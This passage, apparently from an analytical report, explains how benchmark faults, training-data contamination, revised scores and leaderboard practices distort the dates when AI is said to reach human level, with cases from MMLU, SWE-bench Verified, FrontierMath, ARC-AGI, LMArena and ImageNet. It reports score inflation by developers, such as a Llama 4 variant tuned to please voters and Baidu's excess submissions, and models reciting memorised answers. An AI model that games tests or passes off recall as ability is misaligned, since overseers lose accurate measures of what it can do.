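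Systems built specially for the benchmark have a separate history. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winning entry from Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%. Competition entries must run offline, without calling a commercial model, so their scores can't be plotted on the same curve as those of Astra or Claude. A chart of the best competition entries would not yet reach 100%, although a commercial model had done so by the day the results came out.

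## Faulty questions, leaked answers and revised tests

Faults in the test can also make a crossing date wrong. Wrong official answers lower good systems' scores, which can delay or prevent a crossing. Answers that leak into the training data can make it earlier. Repairing the test means that new machine scores are no longer comparable with a human baseline from the old questions.

### The highest score a perfect solver can get

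If a test is graded against its official answers and a share e of them is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 1 − e.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU. They estimate that 6.49% of all the test's questions are faulty, which gives a ceiling of 93.5% on scores.

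The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because a perfect solver would still pick the official answer to some of the faulty questions. The official answer is wrong in 1.42% of questions, and none of the options is right in another 0.62%. The other faulty questions, 4.45% of the total, have unclear wording or several correct options. If a perfect solver picked the official answer to all of these, the ceiling would be 98.0%.

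The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, often apparently because of mistakes in copying from a textbook. According to one official answer, the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% in virology, although by the strict calculation nobody should score above 43%. It got 91% of the questions without faults right, which accounts for about 39 points. The other 21 points must have come from faulty questions on which it chose the official answer.

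So a system's score has two parts. If a is its accuracy on sound questions, and m is the share of faulty questions on which it matches the official answer, then

score = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose the threshold on MMLU is 95% and every faulty question has a wrong official answer. A system that answers every question correctly (a = 100%, m = 0) scores 93.5% and fails, because any higher score requires matching some of the wrong official answers. A system that gets 2% of the sound questions wrong passes if it gives the official wrong answer on at least 52% of the faulty ones.

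Faulty questions lower human scores too. If people get 96% of the sound questions right and never match the answer key's mistakes, they score 89.8%. A machine that gets 97% of the sound questions right, and also never matches a mistake, scores 90.7%, so these faults wouldn't change the ranking.

The crossing date will be wrong if the faults affect people and machines differently. MMLU's expert score is partly based on results from real exams, so errors its creators made when copying the questions lower only the machines' scores, which delays the crossing. But a machine may also give the wrong answers that the answer key marks as correct more often than people do. A machine that scored 94% on the sound questions and 35% on the faulty ones would score 90.2% overall, above the people's 89.8%, despite knowing less.

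A model could give the same wrong answers as the answer key because it memorised the test. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. This is fairly weak evidence of memorisation, because most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one correct option. A model that is good at the subject would often pick the option in the answer key by luck.

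### Fresh questions as a check for leaked answers

If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, it scores c + (1 − c)a. A model that would get 70% on unseen questions scores 73% if it has memorised a tenth of the test, which puts it above a human baseline of 72%. Contamination can therefore make a model appear to reach the human level too early, even if most of the questions have not leaked.

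To detect contamination, researchers can write new questions on the same subjects and in the same format, then compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. A large drop suggests the model was trained on the old questions. The drop could also occur because the new questions are harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new ImageNet photographs. Testing people on both sets helps to separate the two explanations, because harder questions should lower people's scores too.

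Epoch AI can make a similar comparison on FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred difficult maths problems, without writing new problems. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, but Epoch AI holds some material back. If access to the solutions had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest.

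Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports it for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems.

| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
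| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Perhaps those problems were easier. On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but its margin of error is about 15 points. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The results therefore give no good evidence that access to the solutions helped, but they can't rule out an advantage of several points on Tiers 1–3. The comparison on those tiers also can't show whether seeing the questions alone helped, because OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems.

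### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had faulty questions and leaked answers. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own change. It passes if the new code passes automated tests that the model isn't given.

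OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

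They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. For instance, one task's description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others. A further 5.1% had other faults.

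OpenAI audited the tasks where it was most likely to find faults, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If the tasks outside the audit are sound, a solver that gets every sound task right and every faulty one wrong would score about 84%. To reach the median forecast of 88% for 2025, a system would have had to pass at least 22 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

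A system can pass such tasks if it has already learned what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its memory of a later version of the software. A programmer who knew that version might have done the same, so this is a milder kind of leak than memorising the fix.

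OpenAI also found clearer cases of leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone.

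These examples show that contamination occurred but not how many points it added to each model's score, so nobody can use them to calculate a corrected crossing date. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and less serious signs of contamination.

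Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* repeats an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. OpenAI's estimate of the ceiling may be lower because its reviewers also counted tasks that were extremely difficult but possible. The difference between the two estimates matters for any threshold between 84% and 95%.

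Epoch AI tries to prevent cheating during the test by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the later fix. These steps can't remove what a model learned in training. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, which raised scores significantly.

### How FrontierMath changed in June 2026

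When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) combined 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. Epoch AI guessed that these models would solve less than 70% even if the runs were repeated endlessly. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models.

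Epoch AI reported in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released version 2. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

For Tiers 1–3, the changes affected 128 of 300 problems. If correct answers to all of these had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on the old version, the same share that the 127 runs had solved. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the models of 2025 must have failed some sound problems too. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for them may have been faulty.

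GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version, and 82% and 59% on version 2, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty questions therefore badly distorted comparisons with a fixed threshold but had little effect on comparisons between models.

The rise is also some evidence against a leak. If GPT-5.4 Pro had mostly been reciting official answers, its score should have fallen when Epoch AI corrected them.

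The new problems seem to have few faults left, at least on Tier 4. A comparison table in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a best score of 100% on that tier, which would be very unlikely if several official answers were still wrong.

### A human baseline from the old questions

The human baseline for FrontierMath comes from the old version. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team.

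The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this, Epoch AI estimated that the average team would score about 30% on the full benchmark and all the teams combined would score 52%. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because the same method predicted 37% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 19%. The adjusted human scores may also be too high.

If one accepts 52% as the threshold anyway, GPT-5.4 Pro fell just short of it on the old version, with 50%. OpenAI reported 52.4% for its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's 82% on version 2 with the old human score would make it look as though GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed easily, but only because the two scores come from different versions of the test.

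The best solution would be to have people take the new version. An easier one is to rescore both the teams and the models on only the problems that did not change. If the competition problems were faulty at the same rate as the rest, about 13 of the 23 would remain. The average team solved about 4.4 problems, so its score on the 13 could be as high as 34%. The teams together solved eight, so their combined score would be at most 62%. Each of the 13 problems would be worth almost eight points, so a crossing date based on them would be very uncertain.

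Evaluators can sometimes also reuse answers to problems that did change. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains how Epoch AI updated the scores after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. For one problem, only the grading was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the models' existing answers. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, so it had to run the better models again on the corrected problem. Similarly, if a human team gave the right answer and the official one was wrong, Epoch AI could give the team credit now, but if the problem statement was wrong, nobody knows how the team would have answered the corrected problem.

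## Leaderboards, papers and company announcements as sources

The same test result can appear in a launch post, a paper, a leaderboard and dozens of news stories. These records don't always give the same score, and some change after publication. To determine when a system first reached the human level, a researcher needs to know who measured the score, who checked it, and whether the record has changed since it was published.

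### How results get published

The first public record of a new commercial model's scores is usually the company's launch post. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication, and that scores for rival models usually come from published leaderboards. The company checks its own figures and can edit the post at any time.

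Companies also publish system cards, longer technical documents about a model's tests and risks. These should explain how each test worked, but some explain very little. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's own hallucination test, which measures how often the model makes things up.

Papers usually describe the method in more detail than leaderboards or company announcements do. Most AI papers first appear on arXiv, a website whose moderators don't check the results. Peer reviewers may read the paper later, but they rarely rerun the tests. Authors can revise or withdraw a paper, although arXiv keeps the earlier versions.

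Some leaderboard maintainers run every test themselves, some grade answers that developers send in, and some list the scores that developers report. All of them can later correct or remove an entry.

Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI have less reason than a developer to want a high score, but their tests can also go wrong. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old version of FrontierMath, Google's service kept returning errors on 10 of the 290 problems. Epoch AI retried each problem at least ten times before marking it wrong, so the model's score of 38% could have been up to three points higher. In November 2025, Epoch AI also began letting models use ten times as much text per problem, but it reran only some recent, strong models under the new limit. Developers sometimes pay for outside tests. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch AI kept full control over what it published.

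News reports and aggregators mostly copy scores from other records and lose details in the process. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* states that Astra reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't name the harness it used. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions the Provider Adapter harness but calls it inaccessible to rival developers, although ARC Prize has since tested a Google model under the same condition. Even people close to a benchmark make mistakes. The Next Web noticed that François Chollet had given Astra's Standard-harness score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table listed 62.7%.

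### Verified and self-reported scores at ARC Prize

ARC Prize keeps two leaderboards. For the Verified Leaderboard, it runs the model itself on the semi-private tasks, after the developer has agreed not to retain the data. The score comes from a single run. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also publishes replays that show how the model played each game.

AI companies help to fund ARC Prize, which could give it a reason to hide a sponsor's bad result. Its policy is to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and sponsors can't delay this. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its results. If ARC Prize finds that someone manipulated a score, it can remove the entry and announce the removal. Under the 30-day rule, a verified score can appear up to a month after the model's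 release, so the leaderboard is better evidence for the score than for the date.

The second list, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, contains systems that researchers and hobbyists have submitted. ARC Prize gives each submission a light review but doesn't check scores on the public tasks. In July 2026, three systems on this list had reported scores of 99% or more on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, including Tycho at 100%. The first verified score of 100% came more than four months later, by 4 December. A chart based on the community list would therefore date the first perfect score too early, and would rely on games that anyone can study.

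In April 2026, ARC Prize added an entry called the "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games. It has that name because its makers built as much human insight into the software as they could.

No standard deduction can turn a self-reported score on public tasks into a verified one, because some systems score about as well on hidden tasks and others score much lower. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares several systems on the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A program by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. An approach called icecuber, which had won a contest in 2020, fell from 39% to 17%.

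ARC Prize checks outside submissions for such gaps. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Icecuber's 22-point drop would be too large to pass.

A leaderboard's labels can change as well as its scores. The community page now lists all its semi-private results as run and verified by ARC Prize. An earlier copy, which falcor84 shared on the forum Hacker News in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, listed the same kind of result as self-reported. Someone who relied on that copy would have wrongly classed Jeremy Berman's 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 as self-reported.

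Some results are partly verified. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, for example, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Outside grading prevents generous marking, but the developer still chooses the settings and could choose which runs to submit.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which was closer to 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

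Many people were already suspicious of the first score, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

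Most of the gap has a more ordinary explanation. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's own announcement included two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's later result is close to the lower score. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI got the higher score, but suggested it might have used extra computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure that ordinary users couldn't get the same performance.

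Epoch AI gives similar reasons for the difference and adds that the two tests used different problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180, whereas Epoch AI used 290. This probably wasn't the main cause. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved 45. If all 45 were also in the larger set, solving them again would give o3 a score of 15.5%, even if it failed all the added problems.

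ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computation available per question. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 76% and 88%.

The difference affects crossing dates. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview version of o3 beat the crowd average of 64% in December 2024, but the released version didn't. ARC Prize called the released version the strongest publicly available model it had tested, so if only publicly available models count, AI reached this level some time after 22 April 2025. On FrontierMath, the average human team in Epoch AI's competition scored 19%, which is between o3's two scores, although the teams had a harder mix of problems.

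Someone looking for a high ARC-AGI-1 score for the released o3 could have found one of 82%. The model got that score at high reasoning effort, but only on the 37 of 100 semi-private puzzles it answered. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model often failed to return an answer on harder puzzles, so the 37 were probably easier than average.

ARC Prize also handled its old announcement well. It kept the December scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and added a dated note at the top saying that the released o3 is not the model in the post.

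### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. It ranks models by these votes and has no human baseline, so it can't show when AI reached the human level. But its dispute with Meta in April 2025 shows that a leaderboard score can belong to a different model from the one people can use.

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had labelled this version as experimental, but that many users wrongly assumed it was the same as the public one. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta had customised the experimental version to please human voters and should have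 made this clearer.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental model tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoji. LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

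It is harder to say how much the customisation helped. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is far below second place, but the index does not measure voters' preferences.

LMArena's rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that shows a model on LMArena before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

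Companies may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and see the results privately. If they release the variant that scored best, its score will partly reflect luck. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, which should remove most of this advantage.

### Changes to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini compared the Internet Archive's copies of the page and found changes to five metrics. Some of the figures had changed again by the next day.

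| Metric | Model | First saved copy | Later copy | Following day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported |
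| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made the corrections so that users could compare models properly. But Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and OpenAI was considering going back to 5.5%.

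Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. Developers are often still adjusting the model, the harness and the grading in the days before a launch, so scores change. He would like companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Reuel and Hardy were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score.

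Fable 5.1's three FrontierMath scores differ by at most four problems. The second version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for testing. The scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. A new run or different settings could easily cause a difference of four problems. But with a threshold of 85%, Fable 5.1 would have been above it in the first saved copy and below it about three hours later.

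The changes favoured Astra less clearly than TNW thinks. Three of the five improved Astra's position. The other two raised the scores of models it was compared with: OpenAI's own Sol on ExploitBench and two Anthropic models on HealthBench. OpenAI also reversed some of the favourable changes within about a day. This looks more like a rushed launch than a plan to mislead, but readers who saw only one version could not have known that the figures were not final.

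Forlini also found that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists, but 99.99% in the published launch post. ARC Prize's table probably explains the change. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. According to a disclaimer in the post, scores are the best at any effort, so OpenAI may have replaced the maximum-effort result with the best one.

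### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

Teams could submit results to the ImageNet contest's test server only twice a week. Microsoft's researchers reported a top-5 error rate of 4.94% in February 2015. According to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*, a team from Baidu claimed a rate of 4.58% that May.

On 19 May the organisers announced that an unnamed group had broken the submission limit. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as Baidu's. Between 28 November and 13 May, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, whereas the limit would have allowed about 48.

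The organisers described two ways extra submissions help a team. It can submit many nearly identical systems and report whichever does best, partly by luck. It can also use the test results to decide which methods to develop further, gradually fitting its system to the test.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain Baidu's lead over Microsoft. The test set had 100,000 images, so chance would typically move a 4.6% error rate by only about 0.07 percentage points. Even the luckiest of 200 equally good systems would gain less than 0.2 points, and Baidu led Microsoft by 0.36. Nobody can tell how much Baidu gained by developing its methods on the test data, which is why the organisers said the result might not be comparable with others.

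Baidu's team apologised for a "mistake", added a note to its paper, *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), and withdrew the paper in July. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. According to AIwire (2015), Wu denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

The BBC wrote that Baidu was "banned" for a year, but in their letter the organisers asked the team not to submit for 12 months. The letter is the better source for dating results because the organisers also explain in it which results are in doubt and why.

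The withdrawal of Baidu's score didn't change the date when a machine first beat Andrej Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%, because Microsoft's system had already done so. If Baidu's score had been the first to beat Karpathy's, the date would have moved to that of the next valid score below 5.1%.

### What survived of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a website that linked AI papers to their code and collected the best published scores on each benchmark. It had more than 1,500 leaderboards, according to an early count that Coursera repeats. For many benchmarks, it was the easiest place to see how the record had changed.

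Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site intended to replace it, gives the date as 24 or 25 July. The closure removed the leaderboards and the API that software used to look up scores.

The last public copy of the data, with its papers, methods, datasets and results, is still on the code-sharing site GitHub (CodeSOTA, 2026). It is useful for finding possible crossings of the human level before the summer of 2025. But nobody updates it, so it lacks later results and any later corrections to old ones. The scores came from papers, and readers should still check them there.

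An engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, who writes as nielz_r, has since started to rebuild the site. nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code* explains that AI agents read the papers and create the leaderboards, and one person verifies the results for now. The new site covers only prominent papers so far, so it could miss a less famous system that was the first to pass a threshold.

### Which source to use for each fact

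A maintainer's leaderboard may have the most reliable score but show it weeks after the developer's announcement. The launch post is weaker evidence of how good the system is, but good evidence of when the public first heard the claim.

| Fact | Best source | Second choice | Use only to find better sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Test by the maintainers or an outside evaluator, on hidden tasks | Developer's paper, system card or launch post | News reports and aggregators |
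| Settings | Published code, configuration files and logs | Methods section or footnotes by whoever ran the test | Labels on a chart |
| Date | Dated version, changelog or archived copy from the time | Date printed on the current page | Date in an aggregator's table |
| Human baseline | Original human study, ideally with each person's results | Maintainers' description of the baseline | Human score in a company's chart or a news report |

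A verified score and a self-reported one can both be right when the settings differ, as with o3, so it helps to check the settings before choosing between them. The human baseline is best taken from the original study, since some accepted figures, like the old 4% error rate on Switchboard, have no supporting data.

Archived pages help when a record has changed. The Internet Archive saves dated copies of web pages, but only at certain moments. Its 3:11 p.m. copy of the Astra post has the old hallucination rate and its 5:20 p.m. copy has the new one, so OpenAI made the change between those times. Some publishers keep their own archives. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), saved in April 2026, still describes the 300 problems that Tiers 1–3 contained before Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June.

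A score from a paper should be dated to the version in which it first appeared. *Deep Image* came out in January 2015, but the team claimed its 4.58% error rate in May, when the third version was published. Dating that score to January would wrongly suggest that Baidu beat the 5.1% human error rate before Microsoft did.

A system card's changelog can show when a company corrected a score and whether the company reran the test or only fixed a typo. If there is no changelog, the only option is to compare saved copies of the card. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath is a good example to follow because it dates and explains each change and lists the models Epoch retested.

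Code repositories are often the best record of the settings used in a test. ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for each model it tests, with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit (the maximum amount of text it can process or write). A repository also keeps old versions of its files, so readers can look up the scoring code from the day of a test. Programmers can set the date on a change themselves, but the date of a public release or an archived copy is harder to alter.

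## Which date to record and how published charts choose one

A researcher who has settled on the human score, the system and the source still has to choose which event to date. A system can pass the human level months before its developer tells anyone, and researchers sometimes discover much later that an old model had already passed it.

### Six possible events

An AI system can reach a milestone months before the public learns of it, as happened with the board game Go. In 2015 Google's AI lab DeepMind invited the European champion, Fan Hui, to its London office to play its program AlphaGo. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, they played behind closed doors from 5 to 9 October, and AlphaGo won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, 110 days after the last game, when its paper appeared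 in Nature. Anyone who checked the public record in December 2015 would have wrongly concluded that no program could beat a professional under those conditions.

| Event | What its date shows | AlphaGo against Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | A system had the ability by then | 5–9 October 2015 |
| Announcement | The public could know about it | 27 January 2016 |
| Paper | Other researchers could study the method | 27 January 2016 |
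| Leaderboard entry | The maintainers had listed the score | None |
| Model release | Other people could use the system | None |
| Outside confirmation | Someone besides the developer had evidence | October 2015, from people at the match |

The October date is easier to trust because DeepMind was not the only witness. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* mentions that the association helped to organise the match, and Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that a few spectators watched it.

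AI companies rarely publish the day they ran a test, so the announcement date is often the earliest that outsiders can establish. It also seems the best default, because almost every system has one. The test date, if known, is better for studying how quickly abilities grow, and the release date is better for studying effects on workers or customers, who can't use a model that its developer keeps private.

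In Go, the date depends more on which human opponent is chosen than on which event. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9-dan, and Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, thought AlphaGo had only reached the top amateur level in October 2015. Google DeepMind notes that AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts superhuman play in 2017. Winning one short match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was the better player, so Grace adds a calculation. A new version from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version had only an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke Jie, and odds multiply as they do in the Elo rating system, the new version's odds against Ke Jie would be

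(89/11) × (11/89) = 1

That is an even chance. Since the May version won its match, its true chance of winning was almost certainly higher than 11%, and the October version was very probably the stronger player. The date is cautious, because AlphaGo may have reached this level in 2016.

### Dating by interval

When tests are rare, nobody can know the exact day on which a system first had an ability. If the last known result below the threshold comes from time a, and the first at or above it from time b, the best estimate is an interval:

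a < t ≤ b

If b is the day the result came out, the date of the first *public* result at the human level is still exactly b, and only the date when an AI system first had the ability is uncertain.

Grace uses such bounds for early Go programs. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs seem to have played better than human beginners, but there is little evidence about the years between. Grace therefore records the date for beginner level as "<1987" and the time from then to superhuman play as more than 30 years. That time was at most 49 years, because programs could not have reached beginner level before 1968.

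The lower end of an interval is usually less secure than the upper end. One passing result is enough to show that a system had reached the human level by that date, but a failing result shows only that one system failed under one set of conditions. If a mediocre model fails in June and the best model passes in December, the best model available in June might also have passed. The lower end should therefore come from a test of the strongest systems available at the time.

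Sometimes there is no lower end. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to measure how long AI took to get from average to superhuman skill, found that for some tasks people had tested programs only against experts. A program that loses to every champion may have overtaken the average player years earlier without anyone recording it.

Charts with one point per year also can't show when in the year a system first reached the human level. Suppose the best system of 2024 scored 90% of the human baseline and the best system of 2025 scored 110%. The crossing happened some time in 2025, but a line between the two points reaches 100% halfway, which a reader could easily take to mean the middle of 2024.

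### Testing models and people afterwards

Researchers can narrow an interval afterwards by giving old models a new test. They can also test people after machines have surpassed them. A study by Mercor did both. Mercor sells evaluation and training work to AI developers and hires experts as contractors to do it, including 30,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study that Mercor published on 1 October 2026. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, each completed four tasks. Each task required them to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the month-end calculations and produce a table of results. Mercor had wanted to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the best models scored 100% on their own, which left no room for improvement, so Mercor compared AI with unaided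 accountants instead.

The accountants scored about 37% on average, and their individual attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes on each.

Mercor also ran older models on the same tasks and plotted their scores by release date. GPT-4o scored close to 0%, OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, passed the accountants' average, and GPT-5 scored about 69%. On this chart, AI reached the level of a junior accountant in spring 2025, although nobody could have known it until about a year and a half later.

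An average from 12 people is imprecise, but this hardly affects the date. Even if the true average were as high as 69%, an AI system would have reached it by the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The task writers had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, and using 55% as the threshold would move the date by only a few months. Using the best human attempt would move it further.

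The spring 2025 date is good evidence about careful work with files, but much weaker evidence about accounting as a job. The four tasks were originally designed to defeat AI models, with hidden requirements that build on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants didn't know the company and couldn't ask colleagues for help. Barton acknowledges that the tasks suit the strengths of AI models and leave out work such as talking to clients. The tasks were also simplified from a harder benchmark, on which the best score listed in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5%.

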